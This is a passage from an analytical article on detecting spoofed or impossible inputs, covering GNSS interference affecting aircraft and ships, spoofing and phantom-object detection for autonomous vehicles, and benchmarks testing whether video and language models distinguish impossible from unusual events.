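IATA warns that a false position sometimes triggers no cockpit warning, so a pilot is often the one who notices it. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, written for EASA, Franklin (2026) says that after noticing a problem, crews may be unsure at first whether it affects only their aircraft, comes from a technical malfunction or covers the whole area. While crews compare instruments and talk to controllers, they also have to fly the aircraft, sometimes in bad weather or crowded airspace.

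Data from other aircraft can help distinguish a broken receiver from interference, because a fault in one aircraft would not affect its neighbours. EASA uses this in an automatic analysis of ADS-B broadcasts. Each aircraft broadcasts a figure from 0 to 11 for the quality of its position, where 11 means an error of at most 7.5 m and 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. The program looks for areas in which several aircraft have a poor figure after a long enough period with a good one, which suggests jamming. A spoofed receiver may give a high figure for a false position, so to detect spoofing the program looks for pairs of positions that an aircraft could not physically have flown between. EASA then compares the results with reports from crews. It publishes them as averages over 7 and 30 days, which helps airlines to plan but doesn't help a pilot respond to a warning during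 a flight.

In the 30 days to 25 November 2026, EASA listed 49 regions of airspace as affected by interference and marked ten of them for spoofing. IATA's count of GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The count comes from recorded flight data, so it does not depend on crews filing reports, but it can miss spoofing because a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

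Estimates of spoofing itself are rougher. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization counted 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. The second figure is probably larger because it counts flights, and one event can affect many of them. A US government audit found that the Federal Aviation Administration does not continuously monitor for jamming (Ryan, *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, 2026).

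### Ships that were not where they said

Large ships and all passenger ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity, speed, course and GNSS position. On 27 August 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop broadcast two positions at once, one near the Bosporus and the other about 800 km away along the Turkish coast. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) cites analysts who say that tankers carrying Russian oil now falsify their positions to avoid Ukrainian drones as well as sanctions.

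A very simple program could catch this contradiction, because the only rule it needs is that a ship cannot be in two places at once. The rule does not show which position is false, or whether both are. It also does not distinguish one ship reporting a false position from two ships using the same identity number.

Around 21 November 2026, tracking websites showed a very large Iranian tanker called the "Khat Shekan" passing the American naval blockade in the Strait of Hormuz. *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (FleetLeaks, 2026) reports that the monitoring group TankerTrackers declared within hours that the tanker did not exist. Because the track was physically plausible, exposing it required a source that the sender of a false radio message could not alter. Satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements.

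The simplest independent reference for a ship's crew is the view from the bridge. Crews in the Strait of Hormuz have periodically had to steer by eye since at least June 2025, while tracking maps showed stationary ships as sailing in large circles, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Steering by eye requires something to see, and Georgia Tech (2026) notes that the open ocean has few landmarks and that close to shore even a small error can run a large ship aground.

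People and machines both recorded GPS interference off California late on 29 January 2026. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships calling in by radio as they approached Long Beach. *LA/Long Beach VTIS Records Spoofing Event in January 2026 GPS Test Window* (Inside GNSS, 2026) adds that, within an hour, AIS positions jumped on at least seven ships, aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands broadcast similar anomalies, and fixed receiving stations on land recorded disturbed signals.

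A captain might falsify a ship's position, but not the positions of an aircraft and a land station as well. The receivers on all three had different owners and purposes and little in common except the satellite signal, so the signal was probably the cause of the problems they shared.

### The study of 367,000 ships

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning worldwide in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. The researchers, mostly at Georgia Tech, used data from a commercial satellite network to examine AIS broadcasts that more than 367,000 ships sent between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

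They first checked each ship separately. A Kalman filter predicted the ship's next position by assuming it would hold its speed and heading. A reported position counted as anomalous if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was on land. (Large commercial ships normally travel at well below 30 knots.) To exclude brief glitches, they counted an episode only if it included a 30-minute window in which at least 70 per cent of the points were anomalous. An episode ended only after two hours without anomalous points. This gave 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships.

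The next step was to look for agreement between ships. For each episode, a program drew a line from the last plausible position before it to the first plausible position after it. Where the lines of several ships crossed close together, the program marked a possible zone of interference. It discarded ships whose anomalies overlapped with no other ship's. The program found 31 persistent zones.

Raymaker and colleagues then considered what else might have produced them.

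| Other explanation | Why they excluded it |
|---|---|
| Solar storms | The errors are only tens of metres |
| Reflected signals | The errors are at most a few hundred metres |
| Jamming | It leaves gaps instead of a coherent false track |
| A broken receiver or transponder | It affects one ship, not many at once |
| Crews falsifying their own positions | A typical zone contained ships from 30 flag states |

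In a test on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing, the method flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ships in the typical port and never more than 1 per cent, so crowded waters alone do not create false zones.

The headline figure of 22 spoofing zones combines two grades of evidence. In 13 zones, the tracks had a distinctive shape, such as a circle or a perfectly straight line, and outside evidence, such as earlier reports of spoofing, supported the finding. Another nine had only the shape. The evidence for the remaining nine of the 31 zones was only suggestive. The figure of 13 is safer than 22 because team members did the grading themselves and knew which zone they were looking at.

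The clearest false tracks put ships in places any sailor would immediately recognize as impossible. Dozens of ships in the eastern Mediterranean suddenly appeared to be at Queen Alia airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations of the war in Gaza. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that air defences were aiming the false signal at drones or missiles and that the ships received it by accident.

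A case in the Gulf of Mexico is harder to interpret. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there appeared to jump north, south, east or west at the same time, some across thousands of kilometres. American coastal stations recorded the same pattern, which rules out an error in the commercial feed. But both networks receive the same broadcasts from the ships, so the ships' own equipment could still have been at fault.

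The study's case against receiver faults also assumes that they affect ships one at a time, but a software fault shared by every receiver of one model could affect many ships at once. There is no obvious reason why such a fault would be concentrated in one region, which counts against it here, although the zone near the Canary Islands also peaked on 31 December. Spoofing remains the better explanation, but a recording of the radio signal would be far stronger evidence than more AIS data.

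*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes a similar method that keeps impossible jumps only when several ships share them. The method still picked up recurring patterns that were not spoofing.

Because the method requires agreement between ships, it also misses anything that affects only one. Raymaker and colleagues separately examined some of the discarded cases, including the tanker Hyperion, which several governments sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. It broadcast false positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual, so the fault or deception was on board. People in the port could see the ship, so a false position could deceive only distant observers, such as regulators who rely on satellite data. Switching AIS off would have been simpler, but insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign.

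The 5 km threshold leaves out small or gradual shifts, which can be more dangerous because a crew may follow them. RNL (2026), a retrospective by the University of Texas laboratory that built an early GPS spoofer, describes a demonstration in which researchers subtly steered the superyacht White Rose of Drachs a mile off course.

### What is known about the MSC Antonia

In May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah and stayed there for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped from its true route onto a straight line.

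Raymaker and colleagues found the same kind of line in their data from January 2025. On 21 January, the bulk carrier Charmous appeared to leave its route near Port Sudan and follow a straight path, and at least 11 other ships within 50 km shifted in the same way at overlapping times. The false tracks had the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so either the same transmitter was operating in both months or somebody had reused the same settings.

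There is strong evidence that the MSC Antonia received a false signal, and that other ships had received it months earlier. The evidence that the signal caused the grounding is weaker, because the study relies on press and insurance reports, several of which call spoofing only "suspected" or "likely". AIS data show the position a ship's receiver computed, but not whether the officers steered by it, what the radar showed, or whether anyone compared the two.

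### A car that checks its turns

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) compares sources using a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text as input. The model receives 12 frames from a car's front camera, covering four seconds, and a sentence stating how the car's speed, forward acceleration and rate of turning changed in that time. It then classifies the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still.

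A separate program works out the manoeuvre from the GNSS positions and a road map. For a turn, the detector compares the model's answers for eight recent frames with the GNSS turn and raises an alarm if fewer than four match. The detector also checks whether GNSS and the car's own sensors agree that the car is moving.

The models needed training for this. Without it, two existing models, with seven and eight billion parameters, named the right manoeuvre only 32 and 23 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing among four answers would. (The paper's abstract mislabels these accuracies as F1 scores; the actual F1 scores were 0.25 and 0.21.) After training on ordinary driving in Tokyo, without examples of attacks, both were right 95 per cent of the time on roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.95. The two places differ in their signs, junctions and the side of the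 road people drive on, so the models had apparently learned something about how cars move.

Those scores measure how well the models recognise manoeuvres. The tests of spoofing were much smaller:

| Simulated attack | Test cases | Detected by the two models |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS shows a turn in the wrong direction | 10 | 10 and 10 |
| GNSS shows movement while the car stands still | 20 | 20 and 20 |
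| GNSS position freezes while the car drives on | 60 | 56 and 53 |

Aldeen and colleagues created the attacks by editing recorded coordinates, not by transmitting radio signals. They made the false routes follow real roads so that a map check alone would not expose them. They do not report how often the complete detector raises false alarms on drives without an attack, which an operator would need to know before letting it interrupt a journey.

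It is also unclear how much the camera adds. Without images, the trained models still recognised 86 and 82 per cent of manoeuvres. A small network that the team used to choose the most informative sensors reached an F1 score of 0.96 from motion data alone, though not necessarily on the same drives. A speedometer is enough to reveal the contradiction when the position is frozen. The detector compares the two speeds first and uses the vision-language model only to confirm a lasting disagreement. A fair test would compare the model with a simple rule based on the speedometer and the turning sensor.

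Each call to the model took about half a second on a powerful server. Calling it only when something changed cut its use to 14 per cent of the time windows. Aldeen and colleagues acknowledge that a slow drift may not trigger a call if speed and heading stay almost constant, so they propose extra calls at regular intervals.

The detector would miss a drift that leaves the manoeuvre unchanged. For example, a car that is really 30 m to the left of its reported position is still going straight. The team excludes such attacks from the detector's scope, along with any attack that makes GNSS, camera and motion sensors agree.

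The paper then goes further than this allows and argues that a simultaneous attack on GNSS and the camera would fail. It cites a 2025 study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, in which vision-language models resisted misleading shadows on traffic signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflaged vehicles. But reading a tampered sign correctly is a different task from detecting a false video that matches a false position. If the camera and GNSS both showed the same false left turn, comparing them would reveal nothing wrong.

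Combining sensors can help an attacker. Many self-driving cars merge GNSS, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, into one position estimate. Aldeen and colleagues cite two attacks, FusionRipper from 2020 and Ghost Navigator from 2025, that exploit the timing and filtering in this process to shift the estimate without triggering its internal checks. Merging may hide a disagreement between the sources, so a detector should compare them beforehand.

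### Phantoms, odd movement and missing shadows

An attacker can also feed a false object directly to a camera or lidar. In 2020 Ben Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla's driver-assistance system slowed the car. The picture looked enough like a person for the network that detects pedestrians to classify it as one.

Their defence used four small networks, which separately examined an object's surroundings, the light it reflected, its surface and its depth. A projected figure may have the right outline, but it is flat. Giving each network only part of the information made it harder for one trick to get past all four. However, all four used the same camera, so they offered no protection against an attacker who could replace the video.

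Movement provides another check. In 2023 Yanmao Man and colleagues trained a network to infer what an object was from how its outline moved and changed size, and compared the result with the label from the car's object detector. If the detector labels something a pedestrian but it moves like a car, either the label or the inference from movement is wrong. An attacker can change a vehicle's label by printing a misleading pattern on it, but changing how it moves is much harder.

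Lidar data can be checked for shadows, because a solid object blocks the laser and should leave an empty region behind it. An attacker who fires extra laser pulses at the sensor can create the points of a car that isn't there, but the sensor's own pulses still pass through that space and return from the road and walls beyond. In 2021 Zhongyuan Hau and colleagues used the missing shadow to identify such ghost objects. As with the parallax test for drones, the attacker can imitate the signal but has difficulty imitating all of a real source's effects on its surroundings.

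These tests were early work on particular tricks, whereas the vision-language models in the 2025 study faced several kinds of visual attack without a separate check for each. Either approach can establish that an object is physically real and still leave the car with a bad input. For example, if a prankster plants a genuine stop sign beside a motorway, the sign has depth, an ordinary surface and a proper shadow. The car could doubt the sign only because of its surroundings, and to do that it would have to know where road authorities put stop signs.

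## Telling the impossible from the unusual in video and language

A stop sign beside a motorway is unusual but possible, so a self-driving car that treats it as an error may be wrong. A vehicle cannot vanish in plain view, so if the car's input shows this happening, the input must be wrong. In Bayesian terms, an impossible event has a likelihood of zero in every scenario where the sensors and software are working, which leaves only faults and deceptions. An unusual event has a low but nonzero likelihood, so the report may still be true. A system that confuses the two will reject strange but true reports or accept impossible ones. Researchers have tested for this confusion with short videos and single sentences.

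### A test borrowed from infant research

Infants cannot say what they expect, so psychologists show them two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side in one scene but never reappears in the other. If infants look longer at the second scene, they probably expected the ball to keep existing. This is called a violation-of-expectation test. Infants may also look longer at a scene just because it is more interesting to look at, so experimenters usually accustom them to the scenes in earlier trials.

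For a network that predicts video, prediction error replaces looking time as the measure of surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. Its encoder turns video into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the content, and its predictor predicts the representation of the hidden parts. Because the network does not have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details.

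In the test, the network receives the first frames of a clip $x$ and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. The score is

$$S(x) = d\big(p(f_C(x)),\, f_T(x)\big)$$

where $f_C(x)$ represents the first frames, $p$ is the predictor, $f_T(x)$ represents what actually followed, and $d$ measures the distance between the two. Researchers call this score "surprise". It is a residual, like that of a Kalman filter, except that the network has learned both the world model and the quantities it predicts. The network passes if the impossible clip of a pair has the higher score.

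V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. A network that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues also asked two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick the impossible clip, and they too did little better than the untrained networks.

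V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects persist, move continuously and keep their shape. On GRASP, it did not significantly outperform untrained networks on colour changes, solid objects passing through each other, or collisions. Untrained networks averaged 58 per cent on GRASP's questions about support, so features unrelated to physics could distinguish some clips. Still, versions trained on as little as 128 hours of video scored above chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn some intuitive physics from watching video, without a built-in concept of an object.

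### The harder benchmark

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, made up of 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, textures and backgrounds. Each scene has two possible clips and two impossible ones. In the possible clips of one scene, a ball rolling down a path either hits a brick and changes course, or rolls straight on because there is no brick. The impossible clips swap these outcomes, so the ball rolls straight through the brick or changes course with nothing in its way. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a network cannot pass by always rating one kind of movement as more plausible. An obstacle or a turn of the camera hides part of the action, so the viewer also has to remember what was there.

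The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Even these low scores overstate the models' ability. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. They ran the held-out set only once. V-JEPA 2's score on that set corresponds to 97 correct pairs out of 172, and guessing would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time. The predictive networks also had an easier task than the people, because they compared two matched clips while each person judged one clip at a time.

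V-JEPA's fall from 98 to 54 per cent suggests that its success on IntPhys depended on the simplicity of the scenes. Memory is probably part of the reason, because objects stay hidden for longer in the new clips. Most of the multimodal models also did worse when they received more frames. When Bordes and colleagues produced the same clip three times, with differences from video compression or moving clouds that people could hardly see, a multimodal model did not always give the same answer.

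All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (November 2026) returned to V-JEPA 2 with a different method, training a simple classifier on the network's representations of clips labelled possible or impossible. On scenes it had not seen, the classifier was right 57.9 per cent of the time. A similar classifier was right 97.7 per cent of the time when identifying which of four colour and brightness versions of a clip the network had received. A more flexible classifier might extract more information about physics, but information about appearance was much easier to find.

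### What a high prediction error means

Prediction error may rise for reasons unrelated to physics, so Hristov and colleagues designed an experiment to separate those reasons from violations of physics. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In both settings, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| Setting | The sphere stops | The sphere keeps falling | Clip with the higher average error |
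|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible | the possible one |
| Opening | impossible | possible | the impossible one |

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. A researcher who tested only the opening would have concluded that the network understood support.

A working system also needs an alarm threshold, because it receives one video at a time with no matched clip for comparison. Hristov and colleagues chose the best threshold on 24 configurations of the scene and applied it to 256 others. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 53.9 per cent, which is the average of the shares of possible and impossible clips classified correctly. It flagged about 69 per cent of the possible clips as impossible, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on a solid platform. It flagged only about half of the clips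 in which the sphere fell through a solid platform.

Changes in appearance also affected the error. In clips of colliding and falling objects, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a lower error when the researchers shifted the colours or darkened the picture throughout. Replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually raised the error, so it does not simply measure movement. In that test the encoder processed the whole clip before the predictor ran, so the results may not apply to predicting future events from earlier frames alone.

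Prediction error rises for some violations. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduces a network that predicts the result of an action, and reports consistently higher error when an object jumps to a random place. Hristov and colleagues tested this network and two others, and found that giving them the wrong action raised the error, as it should. But changing the colours also raised it, even though the physical situation was the same.

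In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the error is higher in the part of the picture where the violation occurs. The usual score averages the error over the whole frame and several moments, so a network may pass because of an irrelevant difference in the background. They marked the patches in which the possible and impossible clips differed and calculated a second score from those patches alone. They tested 150 pairs on a V-JEPA network at an early stage of training on video from cameras worn by young children. Both scores were higher for the impossible clip in 47 pairs, only the local score was in 24, only the whole-frame score was in 19, and neither was in 60. The two scores gave different results on 28.7 per cent of pairs, and each was right on less than half of them overall.

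The two scores agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs by the end of training, but they had agreed on about as many before training began, so their agreement does not show that they were correct. Scoring only the right patches also did not help every network. On questions of continuous movement, one network fell from about 80 to 54 per cent, while another rose from about 68 to 73. In one example from Xu and Cai, the error at the site of the violation was higher in the possible clip, perhaps because something moved there only in that clip. An operator would need this kind of map to learn why a video raised an alarm, but in use nobody would have marked the right patches.

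### Models that explain the impossible away

A video-language model takes in video and answers in words, so we can ask it directly whether an event is possible. Such models typically err by describing what usually happens instead of what the video shows. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which dominoes fall even though a ball never touches them. GPT-4o attributed the fall to a transfer of energy from the ball. When the ball missed and the dominoes stayed up, which is possible, GPT-4o overlooked the gap between them and reported the expected collision.

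The model may have the information it needs. VideoLLaMA3, a smaller model, made the same kind of mistake about a whole video but correctly identified the gap when asked about a single frame. After training on physics questions, it did worse, using correct physical concepts to describe a collision that had not happened.

Zhao and colleagues built a test of 168 pairs of videos. One video in each pair follows expectations. In the other, either something impossible happens or an expected event does not occur. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so one that always calls a video normal scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25 per cent on average. GPT-4o scored 31 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33 per cent. Neither got any pair right when the violation was an object appearing or vanishing, but they scored 80 and 60 per cent when an object turned into something else.

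To address this, Zhao and colleagues trained models to write down what is visible, then explain it, then give a verdict. The training examples came in matched pairs, so the model could not succeed by recognising the type of scene. The training raised VideoLLaMA3's score from 14 to 42 per cent and that of another small model, InternVL2.5, from 13 to 46 per cent. The training and test videos came from the same collection, but they report that the models also improved on IntPhys 2.

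Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, blame the same bias on training data, in which nearly every video shows something physically possible. They leave the model unchanged but give it reference material. Their program turns 3,482 training videos into descriptions, lists of events, and physical rules with the signs that a rule has been kept or broken. For a new video, it finds stored cases with similar events, such as an object losing its support, and the model checks the video against the rules from those cases. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains for several recent models on three benchmarks, including IntPhys 2. But the method depends on an accurate list of events, which another video-language model writes. If that model records a collision that did not happen, the method will apply the rules to the wrong event.

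Newer models still make many mistakes about short clips. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, 2026) tested two models with detailed questions about the objects, actions and physics in computer-generated videos averaging 4.4 seconds. GPT-5.5, the better of the two, answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly, well below human performance. Questions about actions and physics were harder than those about objects. The 65 per cent figure is not comparable with the IntPhys 2 scores, because the videos and questions are different.

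### The brake and the explorer

Researchers can change one word in a sentence and leave everything else the same. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) uses such minimal pairs to separate three properties that usually go together: whether an event is possible, whether a possible event is typical, and whether the word that decides this is related to the topic. It is possible and typical for a doctor to discover a cure, and the word "doctor" is related to the topic, so a model that ranks "doctor" above "stamp" might be relying on any of the three.

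The tests used base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or answer questions. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The article's text mentions 35 models, but its list of English scores has 40. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." and about 153 others built like it.

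| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Range for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 100 | 96–100 |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 98 | 86–98 |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 97 | 87–99 |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 79 | 69–79 |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79 | 68–85 |
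| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 31 | 17–43 |

In the last row, every model did worse than chance. The models usually assigned a higher probability to a car being given a parking ticket by the brake than by the explorer. In Mandarin, the best score on this comparison was exactly 50 per cent.

Larger models were no better at this comparison. Gemma 2 9B scored 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the older and slightly smaller Gemma 7B. Michaelov and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout their training. The models generally improved at the other comparisons as they trained, but did not rise above chance on this one.

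The study covers one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living being can do. Its English sentences came from an earlier experiment in which people rated the impossible versions as clearly less plausible, so the models' preference was not simply due to odd wording.

### Why sentence probability is a poor measure

A language model calculates the probability of a sentence one word at a time:

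$$\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how likely a writer is to use the word $w_t$ given the preceding words. That depends on whether the event described could happen, but also on the topic, the style and how common the word is. Michaelov and colleagues found that common words raised a sentence's probability enough to affect the results.

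A model could therefore match the probabilities of written language perfectly and still rate "brake" as more likely than "explorer". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "brake" appears at this point in one in 100,000 texts about cars and parking tickets, because of a misprint or a joke, and "explorer" appears in one in a million. The impossible sentence is then the more probable one. Text also doesn't reflect how often events happen. People seldom write that they cooled a drink with ice, but they write a lot about dragons.

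The results may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Michaelov and colleagues chose base models because they wanted to study the knowledge a model uses when it predicts, rather than its ability to answer questions about that knowledge. A reasoning model can first write that a brake is part of a car and that car parts cannot issue tickets, then use those sentences in its answer. Asking it whether a brake can issue a ticket is therefore a different test from comparing the probabilities of two sentences. The base-model results matter most to developers who use sentence probability as an automatic plausibility score, because the score will be too high for many impossible reports that stay on topic and too low for true ones that don't.

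### Looking for plausibility inside the model

The information missing from the probabilities may exist elsewhere in the network. As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or punctuation mark, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and calculates

$$P(\text{possible} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

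The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the results, which amounts to measuring how far the hidden state lies in the direction of $w$. If the probe works on new sentences, the hidden states contain information about possibility in a form that is easy to read.

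Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found such directions by an even simpler method. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, recorded the hidden state at the final full stop of each, and averaged the differences:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

For a new pair, the sentence with the larger dot product $h \cdot \bar{v}$ counts as more plausible. For instance, if hidden states had only two numbers and $\bar{v}$ were $(2, -1)$, a sentence with hidden state $(4, 2)$ would score 6 and one with $(2, 3)$ would score 1, so the first would count as more plausible.

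Lepori and colleagues used four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). They built the directions from one dataset and tested them on three others, one of which contained the sentences from the brake experiment. They class those sentences as inconceivable because a brake is not the kind of thing that could issue a ticket in any world.

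In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions classified pairs at least as well as sentence probability did, including pairs designed to mislead by topic. Smaller models did worse. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to appear, both as models got larger and as training progressed. Young children also find that distinction hard.

The directions matched human opinion better than probability did. In one comparison, Lepori and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the share of people who had said each thing was possible, first from three of the directions in Gemma 2 9B and then from Gemma's sentence probabilities. The figures are percentages.

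| "Someone is about to ..." | People who said it was possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The comparison slightly favours the directions because they give three numbers per sentence, while probability gives one. But three random directions did worse than the chosen ones, so the advantage does not come only from having more numbers.

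This is good evidence that language models can represent the difference between odd and impossible events, but it doesn't show that they use the difference when they write an answer. Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that they might, since adding a direction to a model's hidden states changed the text it produced. Comparing two sentences is also easier than judging one, and a monitor built on these directions would need a threshold that holds for new topics and styles.

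A probe detects whatever distinguished its training examples, which may not be what the developer intended. "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid" is false but describes a possible world, while "this triangle has four sides" could never be true. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones isn't trained to distinguish these two, since both are false, and one trained to separate probable events from impossible ones may classify the first as ordinary. The difference matters to whoever receives the probe's report, because they can check the tower's location in another source. No source could confirm a four-sided triangle, so they would only need to find out how the error arose.

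### Objecting without being asked

Most of these experiments prompt the model to look for a problem. In IntPhys 2, for example, the model is asked whether the video shows a plausible scenario. In ordinary use, the contradiction is more likely to be part of a request for something else. A user may ask why the ball knocked over the dominoes when the video shows that it missed them. A helpful answer has to correct this false premise before explaining anything. Similarly, if one file dates a delivery to March and another to May, a model asked for a summary can copy one date and still produce a fluent, complete text.

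VideoLLaMA3's success with the single frame suggests that a model can use evidence when given a narrow question that it fails to use when given a broad one. Scores on tests with the question "is this possible?" may therefore overstate how often a model would object without being prompted. To measure the difference, a researcher would give the model the same contradictory material twice, once with an ordinary task and once with an instruction to check for conflicts. The test would also need material without contradictions, since a model that objected to everything would otherwise get full marks. It would still measure only written objections, which an agent can ignore when it chooses its next action.

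## Judging whether an adversary would act this way

A system needs to know what brakes can do to notice that a brake cannot issue a parking ticket. Judging a report about an adversary also requires some idea of what a person or a government would choose to do. An observation is implausible if no sensible goal would lead the adversary to produce it. Petrov applied this reasoning when he remarked that nobody starts a war with five missiles.

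### Working backwards from behaviour

Planning means starting from a goal and choosing actions that serve it. Inverse planning reverses this by asking which goal would have made the observed actions a good choice. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used a formula in which people usually, but not always, choose the action that serves their goal best:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta U_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U_g(a')}}$$

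Here $U_g(a)$ is the net value of action $a$ to an agent with goal $g$, and the sum covers all available actions. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses well. The agent acts at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is very high. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior probability of each goal.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes the same formula in terms of costs and makes the agent's choice depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. Beliefs matter because a sensible agent with a false belief can look foolish to an observer who knows the truth.

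Suppose reports describe what an army is moving to a border river, and an observer on the other side considers two goals the army might have, an exercise or an attack. The values below are invented, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Action | Value for an exercise | Value for an attack | Probability in an exercise | Probability in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring troops only | 3 | 1 | 88% | 5% |
| Bring troops and bridges | 1 | 4 | 12% | 95% |
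| Bring bridges without troops | −2 | −2 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Bridges are expensive to move and an exercise doesn't need them, so troops with bridges are eight times as likely in an attack as in an exercise. Bridges without troops make little sense for either goal, so a report of them may be wrong, or the army may have a goal that the observer left out, such as helping flood victims.

These figures depend heavily on $\beta$. If the observer thinks the army is badly organised and sets $\beta$ to 0.5, troops with bridges are only about three times as probable in an attack as in an exercise. The probability of bridges without troops rises to 6 per cent in an exercise and 4 per cent in an attack. An observer who expects disorganisation therefore has less reason to doubt a strange report, but also learns less from a sensible one.

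Baker and colleagues compared the method with human judgment by showing people a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked places. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the place they would expect it to reach through the gap. In the first experiment, with 16 people, the best version of the model correlated with their ratings at 0.97. A simple rule that considered only the dot's last move reached 0.96, so the full calculation mattered in only a few cases, mainly when the last move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

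The simplest version of the model assumed that each agent had one fixed goal, so it could account for a detour only as noise. Another allowed the goal to change along the way, and a third allowed a stop before the final goal. In a later experiment, 23 people saw example paths and judged which of two further paths was more likely. Predictions from the version with stops had a correlation of 0.96 with their answers, while those from the version with one fixed goal had practically none. An observer who ignores the possibility of a stop will mistake the first stage of a longer plan for an error.

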